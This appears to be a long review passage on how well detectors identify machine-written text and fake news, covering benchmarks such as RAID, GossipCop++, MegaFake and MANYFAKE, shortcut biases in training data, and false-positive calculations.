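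Models also differ in their writing habits. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) asked recent models which company's model had written a text and why. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon associated OpenAI's news articles with hedged claims and no comma before the last item in a list. They associated Anthropic's with polished quotations and spaces around dashes, and Google's with common names for invented people.

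Even a single model can leave different traces in its text. A prompt for a tabloid story produces shorter sentences and more dramatic words than a prompt for a neutral report. Fine-tuning on one newspaper's articles makes that paper's stock phrases more probable. An editor who reworks a draft also replaces some of the model's words.

Such changes affect some detectors more than others. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested machine-written disaster messages before and after changing their emotional framing but not their facts. The average score from Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on word probabilities, fell by 0.48, while the score from Binoculars, using the same underlying model, hardly changed. People can also disguise machine text deliberately, and detectors differ in which disguises defeat them.

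### RAID: many generators at one false-positive rate

By 2024, many makers of detectors advertised accuracy of 99% or more, but few had tested their products on shared data. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on about half a million ordinary machine-written texts from 11 generators, covering eight genres, including news. The researchers set each detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%, although one commercial product, ZeroGPT, could not get below 16.9%.

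The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each of four of the detectors caught. "Base" is the original Mistral model, which only continues a text, and "chat" is the version trained to follow instructions.

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral base | Mistral chat | All 11 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 texts | 96% | 54% | 34% | 48% | 61% | 57% |
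| GPTZero (commercial) | 39% | 99% | 97% | 29% | 96% | 67% |
| Binoculars | 69% | 100% | 92% | 62% | 92% | 80% |
| Originality (commercial) | 99% | 98% | 90% | 71% | 96% | 85% |

RoBERTa recognised text from the model it was trained on but missed two-thirds of the texts by GPT-4. GPTZero shows the opposite pattern, and Dugan and colleagues infer that its makers trained it mainly on text from newer chat models. Every detector in the table did worse on the base version of Mistral than on the chat version. Instruction training apparently gives a model a more recognisable style, so detectors that do well on ChatGPT may do badly on a base model that someone has adapted for a website.

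Sampling settings affected detection as much as the choice of model. The detector Binoculars caught every news article by GPT-4 when the model always picked the most probable word, but only 0.1% of Mistral's news articles under other settings. A detector's average score over many generators and settings can therefore hide an almost complete failure on one combination.

Dugan and colleagues expected developers to tune their detectors to RAID, which would make scores on it less informative, so their public leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately. RAID's generators are also now old, so its figures are more useful as evidence of how detectors fail than as a guide to current products.

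### An Italian content farm for about $100

A content farm can fine-tune its own language model instead of using a well-known chatbot. In *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the first version of Llama, trained mostly on English, on 40,000 Italian news articles. They estimate that repeating one round of fine-tuning and text generation would cost as little as $100 in rented computing.

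Native speakers read a passage and judged whether a person or a machine had written its continuation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The speakers were right 83% of the time for the small Llama without fine-tuning, which sometimes switched to English, and 64% of the time for the large fine-tuned Llama.

Puccetti and colleagues then fine-tuned three newer models on Italian news and tried to detect the articles these models generated with DetectGPT. This method compares the probability that a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions. The original usually has a higher probability than the altered versions if the model wrote it, and the difference is smaller for human text. The table shows the AUC for each pairing of generator and detector.

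| Fine-tuned model inside the detector | Articles by Llama 2 7B | Articles by Llama 2 13B | Articles by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

Detection worked only when the detector used the same model as the content farm. It was poor even when the detector used one size of Llama 2 and the content farm used the other, although both were trained on the same Italian articles. When the detector used Mistral, its AUC for Llama 2 7B was below 0.5, which means it tended to rate machine-written articles as more human than human-written ones.

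However, the detector also worked without the farm's exact fine-tuned version. A copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on only 3% of the articles, reached an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86. An investigator who knew the base model could therefore build a useful detector from about 4,000 similar articles. But the farm has no reason to reveal its base model, and averaging the scores of the three candidates, each fine-tuned on that 3%, gave an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.73.

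A fine-tuned classifier needs no access to the generator, but it needs labelled examples. With 8,000 training texts, half of them machine-written, a multilingual version of RoBERTa was right 84% to 92% of the time. With 2,000, its accuracy was mostly below 56%. A new content farm may have reached its readers before anyone can collect thousands of its articles. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that no practical method existed for finding such farms, although they did not test any detector already trained on many other generators.

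### Why one study reports 58% and another almost 100%

Two recent studies of machine-written news seem to contradict each other. In *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, Roy, Imanpour and colleagues (2025) had six language models each write an article from every one of about 7,300 *New York Times* abstracts. Their baseline detector told human from machine with 58.35% accuracy and named the right model for 8.92% of the machine texts. In *Cross-Prompt Generalization in Detecting AI-Generated Fake News Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Vera-Jimenez, Jaeger and colleagues (2026) report AUCs from 0.988 to 1.000, even though they trained and tested on texts from different prompts.

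| | Six-generator dataset | Prompt study |
|---|---|---|
| **Human articles** | About 7,300 from the *New York Times* | 500 true articles from a PolitiFact dataset |
| **Generators** | Six, including GPT-4o | ChatGPT |
| **New in the test** | Articles, but not generators | The prompt |
| **Detector** | A rewriting rule with one threshold | A random forest trained on measures of style |
| **Measure** | Accuracy | AUC |

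The 58.35% comes from a crude method that learns almost nothing from the labelled articles. Several language models rewrite the text, and the software counts how many characters each one changes. The method is based on the assumption that a model changes its own writing least. If every model makes more changes than a set threshold, the method labels the text human. Otherwise it attributes the text to the model that changed it least. It identified the model less accurately than random guessing among the six models, which would be right 17% of the time.

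The threshold was also badly set. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on an enlarged version of the dataset. Changing the threshold raised the rule's weighted F1 for human versus machine from 0.53 to about 0.84. Even 0.84 is unimpressive, because a program that labelled every article "machine" would score 0.79 at the original dataset's ratio of six machine articles to each human one.

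Trained detectors did far better on the same task. Trivedi and Sivanesan (2025), in *Sarang at DEFACTIFY 4.0*, won the competition with several DeBERTa models trained on copies of the texts with added noise. They scored 1.00 for telling human from machine text and 0.95 for identifying which model wrote a text. The baseline was therefore low more because its method was weak than because the task was hard. The perfect score also suggests that the detectors relied on a shortcut, as with ISOT, because the human articles came from web pages and the machine-written ones came straight from the models.

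In the prompt study, Vera-Jimenez and colleagues gave their detector an easier test. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite each false story as a neutral report, a freer paraphrase and a tabloid story. They then trained a random forest on one version and tested it on another, but used the same 500 human articles both times. The forest could memorise those articles, so its score doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag a new human article.

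Article length may have helped too. The features include raw counts of emotional words, and the averages imply about 52 words associated with trust in a human article, compared with 13 in a ChatGPT article from the first prompt. The counts of words for positive and negative feelings were also lower in the ChatGPT articles. Vera-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that machine-written news is emotionally flat, but shorter articles would produce the same pattern. Short texts also repeat fewer words, which could explain why the ChatGPT articles seemed to have a richer vocabulary.

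All the machine-written articles in this study were false and all the human-written ones were true, so the classifier could also have used differences between true and false stories. The two studies' results differ mainly because one applied an untrained rule at a poor threshold and the other trained its classifier on half of the test data. Neither study tested a generator that was missing from training.

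Two studies that separate the effects of a new model and a new prompt found that the model matters more. In *Sem-Detect* (2026), a detector of machine-written peer reviews caught 91% of them when both the models and the prompts were familiar, 67% when the models were unfamiliar, and 65% when both were unfamiliar. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for online debates. Vera-Jimenez and colleagues may therefore be right that detectors still work on text from new prompts, but that is weak evidence of how well they will work on text from new models.

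### Tests on models released in 2026

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how detectors perform as new models come out. They took 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal, all older than ChatGPT, and had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The models date from June 2023 to August 2026. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors on different selections of the rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

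A detector trained on text from the model it was screening typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. One trained only on text from the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A detector can therefore work well through several releases and then fail on the next one.

Detectors trained on text from newer models could also miss text from older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so an operator can't simply replace old training texts with new ones. A model's age and developer were poor guides to whether a detector would recognise its text. For example, a detector trained on a version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3.

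Vocabulary was a better guide. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each model used each word and compared the resulting distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 if two models use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The higher the JSD between two models, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. An operator could calculate the JSD from a sample of a new model's texts and use it as an early warning, although this has not yet been shown to work on future releases.

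Training on every model still left many errors. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 specialised detectors together and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, because the detectors wrongly flagged partly different abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000 but missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

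Scientific abstracts rewritten by a language model are hard to detect because they are short and keep the human author's content. Binoculars and three other public detectors missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model tested. Articles that a model writes from scratch should be easier to recognise, and the best current results on them are much better.

Desai and colleagues tested language models prompted to act as detectors on a collection of public benchmarks that includes news. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as a newer version of Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Prompted models used to be poor at this task. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

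The models could have seen these benchmarks in training, so Desai and colleagues also collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. The strongest models gave the same verdict as Pangram on 93% to 98% of them. This makes it less likely that the benchmark results came from memorisation, but nobody knew who had written the articles, so the models and Pangram could both be wrong even when they agreed. Results were weaker for human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. Claude Fable 5.2 detected AI involvement in 81% of these, compared with 96.5% of the fully machine-written texts.

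Naming the generator is still much harder than recognising machine text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those from eight other companies. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. It named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. An investigator trying to build a detector like the one that worked in the Italian study would therefore often not know which model to start from, especially if the content farm had adapted one of the many freely downloadable models.

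## GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++: true news called fake because a model wrote it

Some veracity detectors mistake signs of machine writing for signs of falsehood, so they label accurate machine-written articles as fake. Two 2023 papers measured this error using true and false articles written by ChatGPT, though the argument behind them predates ChatGPT.

### Style can identify the author but not the lie

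People tend to write in a different style when they lie, and many early detectors relied on that difference. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Tal Schuster and colleagues argued that the difference disappears when a model writes the text, because a model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones.

They built two benchmarks to test this. The first simulates a writer accepting sentences that a model suggests. The researchers took CNN articles, each with a question about its content, and had Grover add a one-sentence answer. For one article about Argentine grain taxes, the question was who had appealed for dialogue. The president had, but Grover named one of her opponents. Annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false.

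A version of Grover's detector fine-tuned on these answers told true from false with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of this accuracy came from length, since a longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement. A classifier that used only length reached 56%. When the researchers replaced Grover's true answers with text from the CNN articles, accuracy rose to 83%, because the detector could now identify the false answers by detecting machine text.

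The second benchmark simulates an editing tool. The researchers deleted "not" or "no" from some sentences in *New York Times* articles and inserted the same number of these words in other places where GPT-2 gave them a high probability. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article and 65% of the time with ten. The labels are imperfect because some insertions didn't change a sentence's meaning.

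The detector did well on some tasks, recognising whole GPT-2 articles with 94% accuracy and *Times* articles to which GPT-2 had added a single sentence with 95%. On the CNN articles, a volunteer who could consult outside sources did better than one who saw only the text, with an F1 of 0.84 against 0.68. Each score comes from one person judging about 100 examples.

### Four classes of article

*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) added articles written by ChatGPT to the two halves of FakeNewsNet to create GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++. The table uses the counts from a follow-up paper, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023).

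| | Human-written, true | Model-written, true | Human-written, fake | Model-written, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GossipCop++** | 8,168 | 4,169 | 4,084 | 4,084 |
| **PolitiFact++** | 194 | 132 | 97 | 97 |

The first paper lists 132 paraphrased true articles for GossipCop++ and 8,168 for PolitiFact++. That can't be right, since PolitiFact++ has only 194 true articles to paraphrase. The 132 belong to PolitiFact++, and 8,168 is the number of human-written true articles in GossipCop++.

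The researchers gave ChatGPT the headline and short description of an existing fake article and had it write a new one. For the true articles, they had ChatGPT paraphrase real ones. Two of the researchers compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals and rated them about equally readable and authentic. A program that measures similarity of meaning gave the pairs an average score of 0.95 out of 1. A wrong number or a missing "not" would hardly change that score, so it doesn't prove that the paraphrases kept every fact.

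### How machine writing became a sign of falsehood

Su and colleagues fine-tuned ten detectors, two sizes each of five models related to BERT. People wrote all of the true training articles and half of the fake ones, and ChatGPT wrote the other fakes. The table shows how often the larger RoBERTa model was right on GossipCop++, before and after the researchers added paraphrased true articles to its training data.

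| Articles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, true | 80.91% | Not reported |
| Model-written, true | 24.24% | 90.70% |
| Human-written, fake | 77.97% | 84.46% |
| Model-written, fake | 99.88% | Not reported |

Before the change, RoBERTa detected nearly every fake article written by ChatGPT, but it also misclassified three-quarters of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The other nine detectors correctly labelled 31% to 58% of these paraphrased articles as true.

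This happened because every model-written article in the training data was fake, which made machine style a perfectly reliable sign of falsehood. On a test set with the same proportions, a program that labelled all of ChatGPT's writing fake and everything else real would be right 75% of the time, since it would get only the human-written fakes wrong. RoBERTa's overall accuracy was 85%.

Another possible explanation is that paraphrasing removes the house style of E! Online, the source of GossipCop's true articles. A detector that had learned to treat that style as a sign of true news might label the paraphrases fake just because they lack it.

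Su, Cardie and Nakov ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. When people had written all the training articles, RoBERTa labelled 84% of human-written true articles and 80% of paraphrased ones as true, so losing the house style made little difference. When ChatGPT had written a third of the fake training articles, RoBERTa labelled only 22% of the paraphrased true articles as true, so the shortcut accounts for nearly all of the error.

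In the same experiment, when the detectors were trained only on human-written articles, without the shortcut, ChatGPT's fakes were not consistently easier or harder to detect than human-written ones. RoBERTa caught 85% of ChatGPT's fakes and 78% of human-written ones, while the large version of BERT caught 69% and 73%. RoBERTa's 99.88%, reached with the shortcut, therefore doesn't settle whether Schuster and colleagues were right to suggest that a model's falsehoods might be harder to detect than a person's.

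The bias is less clear on PolitiFact++. In the first paper, the large RoBERTa flagged most true articles there as fake, accepting only 30% of the human-written ones and 26% of the paraphrased ones. Other detectors did show the bias. The large ALBERT, for example, accepted 91% of the human-written true articles but 60% of the paraphrased ones.

### The cost of the correction

Adding paraphrased true news to the training data improved all ten detectors, which then accepted between 89% and 95% of the model-written true articles in GossipCop++. They also caught more of the human-written fakes, by 6 to 13 percentage points. But Su and colleagues did not report how the change affected true articles by human writers, which the detectors could now label fake more often.

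The second paper makes a similar comparison between two training sets, with ChatGPT writing half of the fake articles in both. When people had written all the true training articles, RoBERTa classified as true 81% of human-written true articles and 19% of those paraphrased by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT had paraphrased half of the true training articles, the figures were 67% and 87%. Including paraphrases in training therefore helped far more articles than it harmed in a test with equal numbers of each kind. In a newsroom where people still write most of the news, it could harm more than it helps.

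Simple proportions probably account for this loss. Suppose that the training data contain equal numbers of true and fake articles, and that a model wrote a share m of the fakes and a share t of the true articles. The probability that a training article is fake is then

- m / (m + t) if a model wrote it
- (1 − m) / (2 − m − t) if a person wrote it

In the first version, models wrote half of the fake articles and none of the true ones (m = ½, t = 0), so all the model-written articles are fake, but only a third of the human-written ones are. In the second version, models wrote half of the fake articles and half of the true ones (m = t = ½), so half of the articles in each group, model-written and human-written, are fake. A detector can then no longer use machine style as evidence that an article is fake, or human style as evidence that it is true.

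The first paper also tried removing the features that gave ChatGPT's fakes away. The researchers trained a logistic regression on measures of style, such as punctuation and emotional tone, then kept only the measures that did not differ significantly between human-written and model-written fakes. This version caught 54% of human-written fakes on GossipCop++, up from 47%, but accepted 72% of human-written true articles, down from 77%. Overall accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Even 74% is slightly below the 75% that recognising ChatGPT's writing would give.

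### Choosing the training mix as newsrooms adopt AI

Su, Cardie and Nakov studied how to train a detector as models write more of the true news. They considered a past in which people wrote all true news, a transition in which models write half of it, and a future in which models write all of it. For each, they varied the share of fake training articles that ChatGPT wrote. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-large on GossipCop++.

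| True training articles | Fake training articles | Human-written true, accepted | Model-written true, accepted | Human-written fake, caught | Model-written fake, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | 84% | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| All human | One-third model | 77% | 22% | 80% | 99.6% |
| All human | All model | 98% | 20% | 12% | 99.8% |
| Half model | Half model | 67% | 87% | 84% | 99% |
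| All model | Half model | 23% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| All model | All human | 29% | 95% | 92% | 4% |

A detector can also learn the reverse shortcut, treating human writing as fake and machine writing as true. In the fifth row, all the human-written training articles are fake, and the detector labels 77% of true human-written articles as fake. In the last row, all the human-written training articles are fake and all the machine-written ones are true, and the detector misses 96% of ChatGPT's fakes.

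The paper recommends training only on human-written articles when nobody knows what mix of human-written and model-written news the detector will be used on. An operator who does include model-written articles should use a smaller share of them than the detector will receive in use, because even a small share is enough for it to learn to recognise ChatGPT's fakes. Raising the share from zero to a third increased recall on those fakes from 85% to 99.6%. Further increases added almost nothing, while recall on human-written fakes fell.

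The scores in the table can be turned into a false-positive rate for any mix of true news. If models wrote a share s of the true articles, and the detector accepts a share h of human-written and a share w of model-written true articles, then

false-positive rate = (1 − s) × (1 − h) + s × (1 − w)

The next table applies this to four of the training mixes. The 9% is roughly the share of AI use that an audit of American newspapers found.

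| Training mix (true / fake) | 9% of true news by models | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human / all human | 17% | 18% | 20% |
| All human / one-third model | 28% | 51% | 73% |
| Half model / half model | 32% | 23% | 15% |
| All model / half model | 71% | 44% | 17% |

Training on human-written articles gives the steadiest results. Training on the balanced mix produces fewer false positives only when models write more than about 70% of true news. But a detector trained on the mix also catches more fakes, so an operator could raise its threshold, trading some of that recall for fewer false positives. The calculation assumes that AI-assisted news resembles a full paraphrase by ChatGPT, whereas an editor may use a model only to shorten a paragraph. All the false-positive rates are too high for automatic removal.

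These detectors can still fail on unfamiliar data. When Su, Cardie and Nakov tested the detectors trained on GossipCop++ on PolitiFact++, the large RoBERTa trained on human text classified only 31% of human-written true articles as true, and the balanced version only 22%. The smaller RoBERTa trained on human text got 78% right, so the results depend a good deal on the detector. PolitiFact++ is also an unusual test because its true articles are about ten times as long as its fake ones.

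The researchers suggest adding some model-written text when a detector has to work on new subjects, because scores then fall less between the two datasets. For RoBERTa, adding this text raises the average over the four classes from 61% to 71%, but does not improve how the detector handles true articles written by people.

The paper also suggests that truth may be easier to judge in machine text than in human text. After balanced training, RoBERTa correctly classified 87% of true and 99% of fake articles by ChatGPT, compared with 67% and 84% of those by people. But ChatGPT wrote the fakes from a headline and a description and the true articles from a complete text, and the fakes were shorter on average. The detector may have learned to tell these two writing tasks apart. Accuracy was only 71% on Grover's true and false answers, which came from a single task.

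### Two later datasets and their labels

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *MegaFake*, built a much larger dataset from FakeNewsNet. Two language models, GLM and Llama, wrote 129,085 fake and 41,706 legitimate articles between them. (The paper's introduction gives these as the totals for each model, but its table of statistics shows that they cover both.) The legitimate articles are polished versions of true stories, or summaries that combine two of them. The fakes are of four kinds:

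- **Sheep's clothing:** a fake article in a neutral tone, or a true article in a sensational one.
- **Content manipulation:** a true article with altered events, statements or numbers.
- **Information blending:** a mixture of a true and a fake article on similar subjects.
- **Narrative generation:** a new article that the model writes from a short message.

MegaFake avoids the worst flaw of the 2023 training data by including true and false articles written by the same models. But it labels its sensational versions of true articles fake, even though the model was instructed not to change their content or meaning. Su and colleagues would have labelled an accurate rewrite true. A detector trained on MegaFake therefore learns in part to treat a sensational tone as a sign of falsehood.

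Fine-tuned detectors did well on MegaFake, where DeBERTa's accuracy was 91% with GLM's articles and 95% with Llama's. These detectors did badly when humans wrote the training articles and machines wrote the test articles, or the reverse. DeBERTa's accuracy was 49% when it was trained on human-written GossipCop articles and tested on the machine-written ones based on them, and 52% when the two sets were swapped.

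Wang and colleagues conclude that human and machine deception follow distinct patterns. That seems to conflict with the second 2023 paper, where detectors trained on human text classified ChatGPT's articles almost as accurately as human ones. The results may differ because ChatGPT wrote its fakes from false headlines, while many of MegaFake's are true articles with a few altered details or a new tone. A detector that learned to recognise celebrity rumours is unlikely to flag these.

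In *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models*, Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe (2025) tested detectors that sorted articles into three classes: real, fake and written by a human, or fake and written by a language model. RoBERTa classified 95.18% of the test articles correctly, and an SVM based on word frequencies classified 91.30% correctly. Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each prompted with three examples, reached 74.57% and 57.47%.

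This scheme has no label for true news written by a model. If a newspaper used a model to produce an accurate report, every available label would be wrong, and a trained detector would probably label it "fake by a language model". Other differences between the classes also raise the scores. Part of the data comes from ISOT, where RoBERTa was right every time, and the real training articles were on average twice as long as the model-written ones.

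Mistral's score is low partly because the three options test truth and authorship together. It correctly identified only 36 of the 327 model-written fakes, but it labelled another 254 as human-written fakes. It therefore labelled 89% of them as fake, but was mostly wrong about who wrote them. Separate labels for truth and authorship would have shown this, and would have allowed a correct answer for the newspaper's report.

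### How far the finding applies to newer detectors

The 2023 version of ChatGPT is now an old generator, and RoBERTa is an even older detector, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the error came from the training data, and it could recur in any detector fine-tuned on data in which all the model-written articles are fake. An operator who updates a detector with fakes from each new model would recreate the error, unless they also added true articles written by the same models.

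A change of generator could also weaken the shortcut, because a veracity detector that has learned ChatGPT's writing patterns may not recognise a new model's text, just as authorship detectors often don't. It would then wrongly flag fewer true articles by the new model but also miss more of that model's fakes. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment with recent generators.

Rewriting can mislead detectors for reasons other than authorship. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) found that changing an article's tone while keeping its facts lowers detectors' accuracy, and that detectors tend to call emotional text fake (*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*).

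Prompted detectors have no labelled training set from which to learn this shortcut. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) provides indirect evidence that they don't rely on it. The researchers had GPT-4o insert believable errors into recent NBC News stories, so only the false stories had passed through a model. A detector that treated machine writing as a sign of falsehood should have done well. Without search results, GPT-4o as the detector had an AUC of only 0.59 on the first round of fakes, not far above guessing. The test is weak because the altered stories kept most of the original wording.

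The AUC rose to 0.93 with Google results. It fell to 0.86 after GPT-4o revised the fakes over several rounds in response to a detector's feedback. Access to evidence made far more difference than anything in the text, as it did for Schuster and colleagues' volunteers.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) is the closest re-test on recent models. It used 50 true celebrity stories from GossipCop, which DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote in the style of hard news. Four prompted models classified both versions. GPT-5.2 labelled 22% of the originals and 32% of the rewrites fake. DeepSeek labelled 10% of each set fake, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors on either.

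The increase for GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance. Its verdict changed for only nine stories, seven for the worse and two for the better. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Even if the increase is real, it is far smaller than the effect on RoBERTa, which flagged 76% of ChatGPT's paraphrases in 2023. The rewriting changed both the style and the author, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

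Subject matter had a clearer effect. In Lai's larger sample of 1,800 true GossipCop articles, GPT-5.2 labelled 21% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 12% of the hard news. DeepSeek's rates were 18% and 7%. Some of the models' explanations described claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as generally less trustworthy. Claude and Gemini rarely labelled either kind of story fake, but a model that labels nearly every article true would have the same result.

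A different prompt helped DeepSeek but not GPT-5.2. When the prompt described DeepSeek as a fact-checker for entertainment news, it corrected 77 of 155 false positives. Its recall on fake entertainment stories stayed at about half, so the gain did not come from calling more fake stories real. DeepSeek's verdicts also varied between runs. When Lai reran the original prompt on the 249 entertainment stories that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake, 94 of the verdicts changed.

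## MANYFAKE: false claims inside mostly accurate articles

A mixed-truth article is mostly accurate but contains a false claim or a misleading context, like the correct report of the bridge vote with an invented bribe added. Most of its text gives a detector no evidence that the article is fake. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) introduces MANYFAKE, a benchmark built to measure how much harder such articles are to detect than complete inventions. It contains 6,798 fake articles, all written by language models.

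The articles grew out of 4,000 claims that the American fact-checking site Snopes had investigated, half of them true and half false. The researchers left out claims with vague ratings such as "mixture". GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote articles in six categories:

- **Direct prompting:** the model invents a story on a given topic.
- **False statement expansion:** the article reports a false claim as if it were true.
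- **Minor misrepresentation:** the article changes small details of a true claim.
- **Fact mismatch:** a true claim appears in a context that belongs to a different story.
- **Contextual fabrication:** a true claim gets an invented background.
- **Style imitation:** a false story copies the manner of an existing news article.

A smaller model then revised the articles. For about half of them, it reworked a single draft up to three times. For the rest, it wrote three versions and kept the one it rated most convincing. One finished article describes the Three Stooges performing at half-time of the first Super Bowl and cites a nonexistent national archive of live entertainment.

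The table shows the share of fakes that three prompted models caught among the 3,390 repeatedly revised articles. None of the models could search the web.

| Category | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1, no reasoning | GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 10.4% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 81.9% | 91.5% |
| False statement expansion | 29.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
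| Minor misrepresentation | 1.6% | 48.5% | 51.7% | 55.2% | 66.0% |
| Fact mismatch | 1.8% | 50.1% | 47.3% | 57.5% | 65.8% |
| Contextual fabrication | 1.6% | 59.6% | 56.5% | 66.5% | 78.1% |
| Style imitation | 12.4% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 66.9% | 74.9% |

GPT-4o classified nearly every article as real. The newer models caught most of the completely invented articles but missed between a fifth and a half of those built around a true claim. Gemini caught more of the articles revised to include invented authorities than of those revised to include extra true statements, probably because an invented institution is another sign that the article is fake.

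### What more reasoning improves

Medium reasoning raised Gemini's average over the six categories from 70% to 78%. GPT-5.1's average fell from 63% to 62%, with gains in three categories and losses in three. Gemini gained most on contextual fabrication and minor misrepresentation (about 11 points each) and least on false statement expansion (3 points), where it had little room to improve. These figures don't support the paper's claim that reasoning helps both models, mainly on obvious fabrications.

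Gemini still missed a third of the minor misrepresentations. Reasoning lets a model compare an article's claims with each other and with what it learned in training. If an article moves a council meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the model's training data didn't cover the meeting, longer reasoning won't reveal the error.

Chen and colleagues found the same limit with their altered NBC News stories. Step-by-step reasoning left GPT-4o at chance level when it had no search results, and raised its AUC only from 0.85 to 0.86 when it did. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims and also found that reasoning helped very little.

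### A test with no true articles

Every article in MANYFAKE is fake, so the paper's "accuracy" is recall. The benchmark can't measure false positives, and a program that always answered "fake" would score 100%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o in all six categories; on minor misrepresentations, for example, it scored 6.0% to GPT-4o's 1.6%. Llama is a much weaker model, so it was probably just more prone to call any article fake.

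The missing false-positive rate strongly affects how many of a detector's flags are correct. Suppose 1% of the articles on a platform are subtle fakes and a detector catches 66% of them. If it also flags 1% of true articles, 40% of its flags are correct, but if it flags 10% of true articles, that share falls to about 6%.

The higher rate is plausible because a model without web access can't easily distinguish an invented recent event from a real one that happened after its training ended. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated some true NBC reports as implausible, including one about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign. Gemini may have reached 91.5% on directly prompted stories partly by labelling unfamiliar events as false, in which case it would also flag genuine breaking news.

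Mixed-truth articles make false positives hard to avoid even for a detector that checks each claim separately. If an article makes n true claims, and the detector wrongly doubts each with an independent probability a, the chance that it doubts at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If an article contains 20 claims and the detector errs on 1% of claims, it would flag 18% of entirely accurate articles. To flag only 1% of them, it would have to err on about 0.05% of claims. Claims are also harder to judge in context. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested systems on 1,913 Japanese claims from language models' answers, and found that the performance of some collapsed when they had to judge a claim within its original answer.

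### Labels from the instructions

MANYFAKE labels an article as fake because the model that wrote it was instructed to make it false. Two researchers checked a sample of 480 first drafts and flagged 49. In 31 of these, the model had refused the task, stated that the story was fictional, or corrected the false claim. Wang, Koneru and colleagues then filtered the whole dataset to remove such cases. The other 18 drafts contained news that the researchers could neither confirm nor refute, and articles like these remain in the dataset at a rate of about 4%.

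The researchers made this check before the revisions. The checks on finished articles covered length, readability and repetition, so a revision could have removed an article's error without its label changing.

The models also had to label each article as a whole real or fake, and could not express uncertainty. For an article with one wrong date, "real" is a defensible answer, but MANYFAKE counts it as a miss. A detector that pointed to the wrong date would be more useful to an editor.

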